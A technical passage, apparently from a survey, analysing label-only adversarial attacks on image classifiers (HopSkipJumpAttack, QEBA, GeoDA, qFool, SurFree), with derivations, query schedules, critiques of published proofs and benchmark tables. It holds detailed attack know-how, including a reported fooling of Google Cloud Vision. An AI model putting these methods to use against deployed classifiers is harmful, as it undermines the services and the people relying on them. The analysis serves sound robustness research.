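I is the identity matrix, which represents equal noise in all directions. The attacker sets β between 0 and 1, choosing a lower value the more they trust g. In tests on ResNet-50, directions from the smaller ResNet-34 improved GeoDA's results. Rahmati and colleagues suggest using the previous step's estimate in the same way.

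This kind of mixing is sensitive to β. Suppose an attacker uses 1,000 probes in 150,528 dimensions and a g whose cosine with the true normal is 0.1. At β = 0.5, the estimate's cosine is 0.065, the same as without g, because doubling the variance in one direction out of 150,528 changes very little. At β = 0.001, the cosine is 0.098, slightly below that of g alone. Combining g and the random probes with the best possible weights would give about 0.12. For attackers who can see scores, *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior* (2019) derives the best weight, so it does not have to be tuned by hand.

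Ma and colleagues analysed two ways to use g when only labels are available. The simpler method treats g as one more probe and gives it a weight of +1 or −1. For 32-by-32 colour images and 200 vectors in total, this helps if the cosine between g and the true gradient is between 0.014 and 0.611. Above 0.611, including g makes the estimate worse than leaving it out, because g gets no more weight than each of the 199 random vectors. The other method, Prior-OPT, averages the random probes into one vector, then uses binary searches to measure how quickly the distance to the boundary changes along that vector and along g, and weights the two accordingly. In theory, almost any g then helps, provided its cosine exceeds that of a typical random direction.

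The benefit of borrowing a direction from another network depends on that network. In untargeted attacks on ResNet-101, one borrowed direction reduced the mean distortion after 5,000 queries from 9.0 to 2.8. On Swin Transformer, one direction reduced it only from 20.7 to 16.5, but adding a second reduced it to 7.3. In targeted attacks on the transformer ViT, a direction from ResNet-50 increased the distortion after 20,000 queries from 8.3 to 11.1. The theory describes the expected accuracy of a single estimate and does not guarantee a better result for the whole attack. In targeted attacks, the ray that reaches the target class in one network also may not reach it in another, in which case the attacker has to choose a substitute class before computing g.

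### HopSkipJumpAttack and QEBA

HopSkipJumpAttack uses the estimate in a loop. In step t:

1. Run a binary search towards the original image to find a boundary point.
2. Estimate the normal there with 100√t probes.
3. Move from the boundary point along the estimate, into the misclassified region. Try a step as long as the current distance from the original divided by √t, and halve it until the classifier mislabels the result.
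4. Start again from the new point.

This loop can make progress with a poor estimate because the step only has to move the image some distance away from the boundary. The next binary search then brings it closer to the original image. Chen and colleagues prove that the loop converges to a point where the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle, though this may not be the nearest point on the boundary. The proof assumes the true gradient and steps that shrink slightly faster than 1/√t.

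On ResNet-50, HopSkipJumpAttack's median untargeted distortion was 9.75 after 1,000 queries and 0.84 after 20,000. The Boundary Attack's medians were 36.86 and 2.71 at the same query counts. In targeted attacks, HopSkipJumpAttack's medians were 71.99 and 10.95.

QEBA keeps HopSkipJumpAttack's loop but draws its noise from a subspace and uses a fixed 100 probes per step. GeoDA instead searches from the original image along the direction it estimates. Reza and colleagues combine GeoDA's average with a number of probes that grows with the square root of the step number, as in HopSkipJumpAttack.

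| | HopSkipJumpAttack | QEBA | GeoDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Unit vectors in all D dimensions | Unit vectors in 9,408 dimensions | Gaussian vectors in all D dimensions or in low frequencies |
| Unequal label counts | Subtracts the average label | No correction in its formula | Chooses σ so that the labels split evenly |
| Probes in step t | 100√t | 100 | Grows by a constant factor |
| Cosine with 100 probes, D = 150,528 | 0.02 | 0.04 if ρ = 0.5 | 0.02 in all dimensions |

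Drawing unit vectors instead of Gaussian ones makes almost no difference, because in so many dimensions all Gaussian vectors have nearly the same length. The subspace from which the noise is drawn matters much more. Li and colleagues ran targeted attacks on 50 pairs of ImageNet images, counting an attack as successful if the mean squared change per value fell below 0.001, which corresponds to a distortion of 12.3. After 5,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack had succeeded on 16% of the pairs and QEBA on 36% to 42%, depending on the subspace. With a limit ten times stricter and 20,000 queries, HopSkipJumpAttack succeeded on 28% and QEBA on 66% to 70%, so restricting the noise to a subspace still helped these targeted attacks more than it hurt them.

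## GeoDA: repeated steps along the estimated normal

HopSkipJumpAttack and GeoDA use the estimated normal vector differently. HopSkipJumpAttack moves from the boundary point along the estimate, then searches back towards the original image. GeoDA searches outwards from the original image along the estimate, because the normal is the shortest way to a flat boundary. Rahmati and colleagues designed GeoDA for untargeted attacks only.

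### The loop

Let x₀ be the original image and b₀ the first boundary point. Step t of GeoDA goes as follows.

1. Estimate the normal vector ŵ at the boundary point b_(t−1) from N_t labelled probes.
2. Turn ŵ into a search direction v_t that suits the chosen norm. For the l2 norm, v_t is ŵ itself.
3. Search from x₀ along v_t for the smallest distance d_t at which the label changes.
4. Take b_t = x₀ + d_t·v_t as the new boundary point and repeat.

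On a flat boundary at distance r, the result of a step depends only on the angle φ between the estimate and the true normal:

d = r / cos φ

An estimated normal that is 60 degrees off doubles the distance d. For colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, the cosine of the error angle is roughly √N/486 as long as the number of probes N is far below the 150,528 dimensions, so d is about 486·r/√N. Halving d therefore takes four times as many probes.

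The formula doesn't include the starting point or any earlier estimate. If the boundary were exactly flat, repeating the loop wouldn't help, and the attacker should use all the queries on a single estimate at b₀. GeoDA repeats the loop because real boundaries curve, so the normal at a distant boundary point differs from the normal at the nearest one.

### The forerunner, qFool

Two of GeoDA's four authors had already published much of this loop in *A geometry-inspired decision-based attack* (Liu, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2019). That paper introduced qFool, which also estimates the normal from labelled noise and searches along it from the original image. It differs from GeoDA mainly in how it divides its queries. qFool starts each step with a small batch of probes and adds more batches until the improvement in distortion falls below a threshold, then moves to the next step.

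In tests with 10,000 queries on 250 images, this rule never led to more than four steps. Over 30% of the images needed only two, and the last step usually took most of the queries. Liu and colleagues explain that a few early steps that use few queries bring the boundary point closer to the ideal one, where the flat approximation is more accurate.

qFool also has a targeted version, which abandons the search along the normal. The first boundary point then lies on the line to an image of the target class, often far away, and Liu and colleagues reason that the boundary can't be treated as flat over such a distance. Instead, the attack moves a little way from the boundary point along the estimate and searches from the original image towards the place it has reached. This turns the search direction only slightly at each step.

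Liu and colleagues tried the untargeted version on Google Cloud Vision, using only the top label it returned. After 1,500 queries, the service labelled a picture of a dog "hair", with a typical change of about two grey levels out of 255. It labelled a picture of a flag "sky" after 500 queries, with a typical change of less than half a grey level. These two hand-picked examples show that the attack can work on a commercial service, but not how often it does.

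### The best direction for each norm

The normal is the best direction only if the attacker measures distortion by the l2 norm. The lp norm of a change v is the p-th root of Σ|v_i|^p. The attacker wants the smallest change that reaches the hyperplane, which requires Σ w_i·v_i = c, where w is the normal and the boundary's position determines c.

At the optimum, moving a little further towards the boundary must cost the same whichever coordinate the attacker uses. Raising |v_i| slightly adds p·|v_i|^(p−1) to the cost and |w_i| to the progress, so the ratio of the two must be equal for all coordinates. It follows that |v_i|^(p−1) is proportional to |w_i|, and

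v_i ∝ sign(w_i)·|w_i|^(1/(p−1))

For p = 2, the exponent is 1 and the direction is the normal itself. As p approaches infinity, the exponent approaches 0 and only the signs remain, so every value changes by the same amount. As p falls towards 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole change moves to the coordinate with the largest |w_i|.

For a two-pixel image with w = (0.8, 0.6) and c = 1, the best l2 change is (0.8, 0.6). The best l-infinity change is (0.71, 0.71), which lowers the largest entry from 0.8 to 0.71. The best change for the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute changes) is (1.25, 0), which lowers that sum from 1.4 to 1.25. The choice of norm matters more for real images. If the entries of w follow a bell curve, moving along their signs instead of along w makes the largest change to any value almost four times smaller and increases the l2 distance by only a quarter.

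The general formula printed in the GeoDA paper is correct only for l-infinity, because it divides the signs of ŵ by a norm of ŵ, which gives the same direction for every p. This looks like a misprint, since the paper's l2 update uses ŵ, but anyone who implemented the formula as printed would get an l-infinity attack whatever norm they chose. The correct version appears in *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015), an earlier paper that shares two authors with the GeoDA paper. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) states the same result and traces it to a 1997 paper by Melachrinoudis.

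### Changing only a few values

GeoDA has a variant for attackers who want to alter as few values as possible. It starts from the l1 problem and requires each value to stay within its valid range. Without that requirement, the best solution would change a single value, but a colour value can only move as far as 0 or 1, which is rarely enough.

The variant first runs the l2 attack to get a boundary point and an estimate ŵ of the normal. It ranks the coordinates by |ŵ_i| and pushes the top k to their upper or lower limits, according to the sign of ŵ_i. A binary search finds the smallest k that moves the image across the estimated hyperplane. For 150,528 values, the search takes 18 rounds and uses no queries, because the attack checks each candidate against this hyperplane rather than the classifier.

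The estimated hyperplane only approximates the real boundary, so some of the resulting images fail to fool the classifier. Rahmati and colleagues therefore shift the hyperplane further from the original image by an adjustable amount. A larger shift fools the classifier more often but changes more values.

With 500 queries, the variant fooled ResNet-50 on 88.4% of images and changed a median of 4.29% of the values, or about 6,500. With 10,000 queries, it fooled the network on 91.2% and changed 2.36%. SparseFool, a white-box attack, succeeded every time and changed 0.23%. Part of this tenfold gap may arise because the variant changes the values with the largest |ŵ_i| first. That order minimises the total change, but to minimise the number of changed values, the attacker should also consider how far each value can still move. If the attack would brighten a pixel that is already white, that pixel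 contributes nothing, however large its entry in ŵ.

### When the steps converge

Rahmati and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for the l2 attack with unlimited probes. If the curvature κ, defined by the largest ball that fits against the boundary, satisfies κr < 1, then the distances d_t converge to the shortest distance r. The convergence is linear, meaning that in the limit each step multiplies the excess distance by the same factor λ:

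(d_(t+1) − r) / (d_t − r) → λ, with λ < 1

A spherical boundary of radius R shows where λ comes from. Suppose the search direction differs from the shortest path by a small angle θ. The search then meets the boundary at a distance of about rθ to the side of the nearest point. The normal of a sphere turns by an angle of 1/R for each unit of distance along the surface, so at the new boundary point it is off by rθ/R, which equals κrθ. This normal is the next search direction. Each step therefore multiplies the angle by κr. The excess distance grows with the square of the angle, so

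λ = (κr)²

The paper's appendix gives a different factor, r²(R − r) / (R²(R + r)), because its derivation combines a triangle for a boundary that curves around the image with one for a boundary that curves away from it. At κr = 0.5, the appendix's factor is 0.08, while the correct value is 0.25. Both factors are below 1 whenever κr < 1, so the error doesn't affect the claim that convergence is linear.

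A more serious gap is that κr < 1 does not by itself guarantee convergence. On the earlier parabola, y = x²/4 + 1, the shortest distance is 1 and the tightest bend has a radius of 2, so κr is 0.5. Yet an attack that reaches (2, 2) alternates between that point and (−2, 2) forever, even with exact normals.

The proof excludes such cases by also assuming tan²θ ≤ 0.2·R/r, a condition missing from the theorem's statement. On the parabola, this limits θ to about 32 degrees, while (2, 2) lies at 45 degrees. A random starting direction meets the condition only if the boundary is almost perfectly flat. The theorem therefore applies to the end of an attack, when the direction is already good, but not to the approach from a distant starting point.

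### How GeoDA divides its queries

With a limited budget, the attacker has to choose between a few accurate steps and many rough ones. A second theorem bounds the distance after T steps. The excess d_T − r differs from λ^T·(d₀ − r) by at most

e = γ · Σ_i λ^(T−i)·d_i / √N_i

where γ is about 390 for these images. The term λ^T·(d₀ − r) is due to curvature, and more probes can't reduce it. If λ = 0.6 and the attack starts at a distance of 40 with r = 0.2, one step leaves an excess of 24 even with a perfect estimate, while six steps leave 1.9. This is why a single step fails on a curved boundary.

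The sum e comes from noise in the estimates. Noise in step i is multiplied by λ once for every later step, so in a run of six steps, an error in the first step shrinks to 8% of its original size. Early steps can be rough because each new search starts from the original image, and an earlier mistake only affects where the attacker makes the next estimate.

To find the best division, Rahmati and colleagues minimise e for a fixed total number of probes. One more probe in step i lowers e by an amount proportional to λ^(−i)·d_i / N_i^(3/2). At the optimum this amount is the same for every step, so N_i is proportional to (λ^(−i)·d_i)^(2/3). If the distances d_i are nearly equal, it follows that

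N_(t+1) / N_t = λ^(−2/3)

With λ = 0.6, each step uses 1.41 times as many probes as the one before. GeoDA chooses the number of steps so that the first gets about 70 probes, which gives six steps for 1,000 queries, ten for 5,000 and fourteen for 20,000. Starting from exactly 70, six steps would use about 70, 98, 138, 194, 273 and 384 probes. These add up to 1,157, so GeoDA scales them down to 60, 85, 119, 168, 236 and 332 to fit a budget of 1,000.

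The schedule is best seen as a sensible rule with one tuned setting, because its derivation is weaker than it looks. The derivation assumes that the distances are nearly equal, which is true only towards the end of an attack. Early on, when each step still multiplies the distance by about λ, the same formula would give every step an equal share. The noise bound is also very loose. For 384 probes, it allows the estimate and the true normal to differ by 20, though two unit vectors can differ by at most 2. No one measured λ, and Rahmati and colleagues chose 0.6 by trying different values on ten images. If that value really were (κr)², the boundary's radius of curvature would be only 1.3 times the shortest distance.

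The tuning runs do show, however, that the boundary cannot be flat over the distances at which these attacks begin. GeoDA did worst when λ was close to 0, which puts all the probes into one step, or close to 1, which divides them evenly. On a flat boundary, the single step would do better than the schedule, because an estimate from 1,000 probes would lead to a crossing at about 15r, while the schedule's last step, with 332 probes, would lead to one at 27r. Yet in a direct comparison of the three schedules, the single step did worst.

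### Results on ImageNet

Rahmati and colleagues tested the attack on ResNet-50 with 350 correctly classified ImageNet images of 224 by 224 pixels. The median l2 distortions were:

| Queries | Boundary Attack | qFool | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA, all dimensions | GeoDA, low frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47.92 | 16.05 | 14.56 | 11.76 | 8.16 |
| 5,000 | 24.67 | 7.52 | 4.01 | 3.35 | 2.51 |
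| 20,000 | 5.13 | 1.12 | 1.85 | 1.06 | 1.01 |

GeoDA had the lowest median at every budget, but its lead over qFool nearly disappeared at 20,000 queries. The probes within a step are independent of one another, so an attacker can send them all in one round. At 20,000 queries GeoDA took 14 steps, fewer than HopSkipJumpAttack (42) and the Boundary Attack (800) but more than qFool (three).

In the l-infinity norm, restricting the noise to low frequencies helped more than in l2, and the benefit lasted. After 1,000 queries, the median perturbation was 0.053 with noise in all dimensions and 0.022 with low-frequency noise. After 20,000 queries, the medians were 0.009 and 0.003. The paper does not explain why the l2 results differ. One possible reason is that taking the signs of a smooth pattern creates sharp edges, which restore some of the high frequencies that the restriction removed. A change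 of 0.003 is less than one grey level, so an attacker would have to round it up on a service that accepts only 8-bit images.

The paper's table also lists two white-box attacks, DeepFool at 0.026 and Carlini and Wagner's attack at 0.034, but these figures are squared distances. Liu and colleagues report mean squared changes of 1.71 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.26 × 10⁻⁷ per value for the same attacks on ResNet-50, and multiplying by 150,528 values gives 0.026 and 0.034. The actual distances are therefore about 0.16 and 0.18. The other rows appear to be ordinary distances, since qFool's result from the 2019 paper converts to a distance of 3.9 after 10,000 queries, which falls between the table's values for 5,000 and 20,000. GeoDA's best median was thus about six times DeepFool's, rather than the roughly 40 times obtained by comparing the table's figures directly.

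With r = 0.16, GeoDA's results can also be compared with those expected for a flat boundary. The last step uses about 330, 1,490 and 5,800 probes at the three budgets. For these probe counts, the formula r/cos φ predicts distortions of 4.3, 2.0 and 1.0 in all dimensions, while the measured medians were 11.76, 3.35 and 1.06. The close match at 20,000 queries may be partly luck, because DeepFool does not always find the shortest distance. But the gap shrinks as the budget grows, as one would expect if the boundary is curved far from the image and nearly flat close to it.

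It is less certain how far GeoDA's lead extends to other settings. In its original tests, on different ImageNet images, HopSkipJumpAttack had a median of 0.84 after 20,000 queries, lower than any of GeoDA's. The GeoDA paper's appendix lists medians of 17.91, 6.38 and 1.87 for ResNet-101 under budgets of 500, 2,000 and 10,000 queries. At least one set of budgets must be wrong, because the appendix repeats the ResNet-50 figures that the main table gives for 1,000, 5,000 and 20,000 queries.

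Ma and colleagues later compared the attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images and found that GeoDA's advantage was greatest at small query budgets. On Inception-v4, its mean distortion after 2,000 queries was 20.1, against 44.5 for HopSkipJumpAttack. On the transformer ViT, GeoDA was also ahead after 2,000 queries, with 12.9 against 19.4, but it was behind after 8,000 (7.2 against 6.6) and 10,000 (6.3 against 5.6). GeoDA also did less well in the tests published with SurFree, an attack that does not estimate the normal.

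## SurFree: searching circles without estimating the normal

GeoDA improves its image only at the end of each step, so the distortion stays constant while the attack estimates the normal. Maho and colleagues plotted distortion against queries for a picture of a lizard and found such plateaus in GeoDA, QEBA and HopSkipJumpAttack. Their attack, SurFree (for "surrogate-free"), uses no queries to estimate the normal. It picks a random direction, finds how much closer to the original that direction can bring the image, and moves on to the next.

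Maho and colleagues observed that the number of probes per step hardly affects how fast HopSkipJumpAttack converges, because rougher estimates of the normal give smaller but more frequent improvements. This is expected if the boundary is flat, since the squared cosine between an estimate and the true normal is then about 0.64·N/D for N probes in D dimensions, and ten steps of 10 probes gain about as much as one step of 100. They therefore set the number of probes to zero.

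### Why the closest point lies on a circle

Let x₀ be the original image and x_B a boundary point at distance d from it. Let u be the unit vector from x₀ towards x_B, and v a random unit vector perpendicular to u. SurFree searches only the plane through x₀ that contains u and v. If the boundary is flat, it cuts this plane in a straight line through x_B.

Let p be the point on that line closest to x₀. The segment from x₀ to p meets the line at a right angle, and x_B is also on the line, so the triangle with corners x₀, p and x_B has a right angle at p. By Thales's theorem, p lies on the circle whose diameter is the segment from x₀ to x_B. The attacker knows this circle even without knowing where the line runs.

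If the line's normal makes an angle ψ with u, the closest point on the line lies at angle ψ from u, at distance d·cos ψ. With d = 10 and ψ = 30 degrees, the distance falls to 8.66. If ψ is zero, the line is tangent to the circle at x_B, and no adversarial point in this plane is closer than x_B.

The points on the circle are

z(θ) = x₀ + d·cos θ·(u·cos θ + v·sin θ)

The point z(θ) is x_B at θ = 0 and x₀ at θ = ±90 degrees. It is misclassified if cos θ·cos(θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ, which simplifies to cos(2θ − ψ) ≥ cos ψ and holds exactly when θ lies between 0 and ψ. The label therefore changes only once as the attacker moves along the circle from x_B in the direction of increasing θ, and a binary search over the angle finds the change. With ψ at 30 degrees, a query at 20 degrees returns a wrong label, while queries at 35 and −10 degrees return the right one.

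The circle also gives each query the best chance of success. Suppose the attacker wants to cut the distance by a fraction α, and queries the point at distance (1 − α)d and angle θ. This point is misclassified if θ has the same sign as ψ and

|(1 − (1 − α)·cos θ) / ((1 − α)·sin θ)| ≤ |tan ψ|

The attacker controls everything on the left side but doesn't know ψ. The left side is smallest when cos θ = 1 − α, which puts the query on the circle. To cut the distance by 6%, the attacker should query at 20 degrees, which works whenever ψ is at least 20 degrees. At the same distance, a query at 10 degrees works only if ψ is at least 24.6 degrees, and one at 30 degrees works only if ψ is at least 21.6 degrees.

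### One round of the algorithm

Like the other attacks, SurFree starts from a noisy copy of the original image (or an image of the target class) and uses binary search to find a point on the boundary. It then runs in rounds of four steps each.

1. Draw a random direction. Subtract its components along u and along the last 100 directions tried, and rescale the rest to length one. This gives v.
2. Query the circle at 30, −30, 20, −20, 10 and −10 degrees, in that order, and stop at the first wrong label. Both signs are necessary because the attacker doesn't know on which side of u the normal lies.
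3. If, say, 20 degrees was the first to succeed, run a binary search between 20 and 30 degrees. It takes at most ten queries and stops early once the interval is shorter than 1% of d, which at these angles takes about five. The result is the new boundary point.
4. After a success, increase the largest angle, θ_max, by about 2%. If all six queries fail, drop the direction and reduce θ_max by 2%. The other angles stay at two thirds and one third of θ_max.

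A wrong label in the second step is already an improvement, because every point on the circle is closer to the original than x_B. At 30 degrees the distance drops by 13% with one query. (In the printed pseudo-code, a direction that succeeds only at the sixth angle counts as a failure, which is presumably a slip.)

Subtracting earlier directions makes sense because, on a flat boundary, the attack has already found the closest point those directions can reach. It helps more on small images. A handwritten digit of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 dimensions, so excluding 100 that the attack has already searched raises the average gain per direction by about 15%. Half the frequencies of a 224-by-224 colour image give 75,264 dimensions, so excluding 100 raises the gain by only about 0.1% if the directions are spread evenly over all of them.

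The paper does not spell this out, but θ_max settles where about half of all directions succeed, because its increases and decreases are the same size. If the angles ψ follow a bell curve, the half that SurFree drops has the smallest angles and would have supplied only about 7% of the total gain.

The order of the six queries, largest angles first, is harder to justify. On a flat boundary, a wrong label at 30 degrees implies one at 10, so if both 10 and −10 fail, the other four angles must fail too. Starting with the smallest angles would let the attacker drop a bad direction after two queries instead of six. Starting with the largest may still be better on a curved boundary, where a large angle can succeed even when the small ones fail.

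### Bent boundaries and the interpolation option

If the boundary bends, the point where it crosses the circle is no longer the closest one in the plane. SurFree has an optional extra step for this, which Maho and colleagues adapted from a 2007 attack on watermarks. Let θ* be the angle from the binary search. A further binary search, along the ray at θ*/2, finds a third boundary point at distance δ. The attack fits a parabola to the three distances as a function of angle and takes its lowest point:

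θ̂ = (θ*/4) · (4δ − d(cos θ* + 3)) / (2δ − d(cos θ* + 1))

One last binary search finds the boundary along that ray, and the attack keeps the closest point it has found.

On the earlier parabola, y = x²/4 + 1, GeoDA makes no progress from the boundary point (2, 2), which is 2.83 from the image at (0, 0), although the shortest distance is 1. SurFree's circle for that point crosses the boundary again at about (−0.41, 1.04), which is 1.12 from the image. With θ* = 66.6 degrees and δ = 1.03, the formula gives θ̂ = 48.4 degrees, and the boundary in that direction is 1.003 from the image. SurFree would need several rounds to get that far, because its first search never goes beyond 40 degrees. On a flat boundary the option gains nothing. With ψ at 30 degrees it gives 28.8 degrees, which is slightly worse.

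In tests on 100 handwritten digits with up to 1,000 queries, the two extra binary searches used too many queries for the improvement they gave. The interpolation sometimes reduced the distortion a lot, depending on the direction, but the average fell more slowly and results varied more between runs. A variant that skipped the binary search over the angle and kept the first misclassified point was competitive only at the start. Maho and colleagues conclude that treating the boundary as flat is good enough to reduce the distortion quickly. They also found that using more than three angles per sign did not help, and that the 2% rate could take other values as long as it was not zero.

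### Choosing the directions

For photographs, SurFree draws its directions from a limited set of changes. It divides the image into 8-by-8-pixel blocks, as JPEG does, and uses the discrete cosine transform to write each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns. It keeps the lower-frequency half of the patterns and gives each one a random value of −1, 0 or 1. It then multiplies each value by tanh(|X|), where X is the strength of the same pattern in the original image, and transforms the result back into pixels.

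The multiplication puts most of the change where the image already has strong patterns, so that existing texture hides it. For weak patterns, tanh is nearly proportional to the pattern's strength, but it levels off at 1, which keeps a few sharp edges from dominating the direction. A pattern of strength 3 is 30 times as strong as one of strength 0.1 but gets only ten times the weight.

Maho and colleagues compared several ways of drawing directions on ImageNet. The mean distortions were:

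| Patterns | Weighting | Share kept | 100 queries | 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixels | None | 100% | 27.23 | 17.20 |
| Whole image | None | 50% | 26.50 | 15.35 |
| Whole image | None | 25% | 32.08 | 21.23 |
| 8-by-8 blocks | None | 50% | 19.49 | 10.69 |
| 8-by-8 blocks | None | 25% | 18.26 | 9.93 |
| 8-by-8 blocks | \|X\| | 50% | 20.11 | 11.96 |
| 8-by-8 blocks | \|X\| | 25% | 20.29 | 12.22 |
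| 8-by-8 blocks | tanh(\|X\|) | 50% | 17.38 | 10.22 |
| 8-by-8 blocks | tanh(\|X\|) | 25% | 18.20 | 10.61 |

Switching from whole-image patterns to blocks lowered the distortion after 1,000 queries by 30%, while tanh weighting lowered it by only another 4%. Unweighted blocks with a quarter of the patterns did best at 1,000 queries, but the researchers chose tanh weighting with half the patterns because it did best at 100 queries.

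SurFree did worse with whole-image patterns limited to a quarter of the frequencies than with single pixels. This is puzzling because GeoDA and QEBA both benefit from restricting their noise to the same kind of low frequencies. The paper warns against removing too many frequencies but doesn't explain why doing so would hurt SurFree sooner than the other two.

### Why it starts fast and slows down

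Let c be the cosine of the angle between the current direction u and the true normal w. On a flat boundary at distance r, the current distance is d = r/c. A new direction v has some component a along w. The normal of the line in the plane of u and v then satisfies tan ψ = a/c, and after a complete search of the circle the squared cosine has grown from c² to

c² + a²

In D dimensions, a² averages (1 − c²)/(D − 1). Each direction thus adds roughly the same small amount to the squared cosine, and trying D − 1 mutually perpendicular directions would bring it to exactly 1. As c grows, each addition shortens the distance by a smaller percentage. With D = 5,000, a typical direction adds 0.0002, which shortens the distance by 3.8% when c is 0.05 (c² = 0.0025) but by only 0.03% when c is 0.5 (c² = 0.25).

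Each halving of the distance therefore takes four times as many directions as the one before. Raising the cosine from 0.05 to 0.1 takes about 38 directions, from 0.1 to 0.2 about 150, and from 0.2 to 0.4 about 600. SurFree uses roughly seven queries per direction, including failures and binary searches, so the third halving takes around 4,200 queries.

For small gains, this is the same formula, ((d/m)² − 1)/2D, that limits the Boundary Attack's random steps. SurFree does better because it searches fewer dimensions, tries both signs of every direction, and takes the full gain from a good direction before trying another.

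On a flat boundary, however, estimating the normal makes better use of the same queries. A thousand probes in 5,000 dimensions give a cosine of 0.34. Starting from 0.05, SurFree would try about 140 directions with those queries and reach 0.17, which leaves the image twice as far away. A probe takes one query, while testing a direction on the circle takes several, so the observation about HopSkipJumpAttack doesn't show that using no probes is best.

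SurFree's early lead in experiments must therefore have other causes. One is probably curvature, because a normal estimated far from the image can point the wrong way by the time the attack gets closer. SurFree moves only to points that are closer to the image and that a query has shown to be misclassified. The block patterns are another cause, since the rival attacks did not use them.

For a smooth, convex boundary, Maho and colleagues cite Yurii Nesterov's 2012 analysis of coordinate descent, a method that improves one coordinate at a time. Repeated passes over a set of perpendicular directions converge to a local minimum, at an average rate essentially the same as the worst-case rate of gradient descent. But an attacker who sees only labels needs queries to estimate each gradient, and Maho and colleagues leave open which method would then need fewer queries overall.

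The measured decrease is slightly faster than the flat model allows. If the squared cosine grows by a fixed amount per query, ten times as many queries can shorten the distance by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.2. Between 1,000 and 10,000 queries, SurFree's mean distortion on ImageNet fell from 10.2 to 2.7, a factor of 3.8. Curvature may explain the difference, as may the binary searches, which get shorter as θ_max shrinks.

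The second direction in the circle construction doesn't have to be random. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) describes CGBA as combining SurFree's search in a plane with GeoDA's estimate of the normal.

### The benchmark

Maho and colleagues compared SurFree with HopSkipJumpAttack, GeoDA and QEBA on 350 ImageNet photographs that the network ResNet-18 classified correctly. They ran GeoDA and QEBA from the original authors' code with default settings, and started every attack on a given photograph from the same misclassified image. The success rates were:

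| Queries | Target distortion | HopSkipJumpAttack | GeoDA | QEBA | SurFree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 30 | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.73 |
| 2,000 | 5 | 0.13 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.50 |

SurFree had the highest success rate in every row, but only the differences at 500 queries are large. With 350 images, a success rate near one half has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.31 against 0.30 is a tie and 0.73 against 0.70 is nearly a tie.

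Mean distortion shows the same pattern. SurFree's mean fell fastest over the first 750 queries, and QEBA had the lowest mean from about 3,750 queries onwards. At 10,000 queries the means were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree, 3.48 for a version of HopSkipJumpAttack that starts with 10 probes per step instead of 100, and 4.63 for GeoDA. On handwritten digits, where no attack used dimension reduction, SurFree led up to about 5,000 queries.

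Part of SurFree's lead on photographs comes from its block patterns. When it used whole-image patterns, as the competing methods do, it was ahead only for about the first 800 queries. Running GeoDA and QEBA with block patterns too would have been a fairer test of the circle search, but the paper reports no such run.

Results vary widely between images. On a photograph of a chickadee, SurFree reached a distortion of 2.6 after 100 queries, while GeoDA was at 18.9 and QEBA at 60.6. On a king penguin, SurFree was at 5.4 after 1,000 queries, while the other two had both reached 2.6. QEBA's adversarial images often kept the label of their starting point, such as "stingray", so they sometimes settled on a part of the boundary far from the part nearest the original image.

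SurFree took 7.8 seconds per image for 1,000 queries, compared with 4.1 for HopSkipJumpAttack, 9.6 for GeoDA and 9.8 for QEBA.

### Two sets of results for GeoDA

GeoDA's mean of 4.63 after 10,000 queries looks much worse than the results Rahmati and colleagues published for their own attack, but the two papers measured different things. With low-frequency noise, Rahmati and colleagues report 2.51 after 5,000 queries and 1.01 after 20,000, so a figure for 10,000 should lie between those.

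The most important difference is that the GeoDA paper reports medians, while the SurFree paper reports means. A few images that need large distortions can raise the mean considerably without affecting the median. For example, five images with distortions of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 16 have a median of 2 and a mean of 4.6. The SurFree paper's success rates allow a rough comparison of medians. In its benchmark, GeoDA got below 10 on 52% of the images within 1,000 queries, so its median was just under 10. This is fairly close to the median of 8.16 that the GeoDA paper reports for the same budget.

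The papers also attacked different networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, on separate random selections of images and from different starting points.

The way each paper counts queries may add to the gap. Rahmati and colleagues planned GeoDA's steps to fit each budget, so the last step ended when the queries ran out. The SurFree paper tracks distortion continuously, so a measurement taken partway through a step misses any improvement that step would have made. If the first step has 70 probes, the fifth ends after about 770 queries and the sixth after about 1,160, so a measurement at 1,000 shows the result of the fifth. That measurement fairly reflects what an attacker has after 1,000 queries, but GeoDA would have divided its queries differently if its steps had been planned for that budget.

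### Later tests

Later comparisons rank the attacks differently. Xu and colleagues ran them on Inception-v4 and Swin Transformer, and Ma and colleagues, an overlapping team, on ViT. Each test used 1,000 ImageNet images, and the untargeted mean distortions were:

| Network | Queries | GeoDA | SurFree | QEBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v4 | 2,000 | 20.1 | 38.5 | 16.5 |
| Inception-v4 | 10,000 | 9.7 | 13.8 | 3.7 |
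| Swin Transformer | 2,000 | 36.9 | 34.3 | 31.1 |
| Swin Transformer | 10,000 | 19.1 | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| ViT | 2,000 | 12.9 | 19.0 | – |
| ViT | 10,000 | 6.3 | 6.3 | – |

GeoDA beat SurFree on Inception-v4 but lost to it on Swin Transformer. On ViT, GeoDA led at first, then SurFree caught up. QEBA beat both in every comparison that included all three, even at 2,000 queries, where SurFree had led in its own benchmark.

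SurFree's early results are so much worse here that the choice of network may not fully explain them. Its mean on Inception-v4 after 2,000 queries is more than twice its mean on ResNet-18 after 100. Larger images account for a factor of only 1.3. Ma and colleagues adapted the official code, switched the interpolation off and kept the lower half of the frequencies, as in the original. Their list of settings does not specify whether the patterns covered blocks or the whole image, a choice that made a large difference in the SurFree paper's tests. A more distant starting point could also be responsible.

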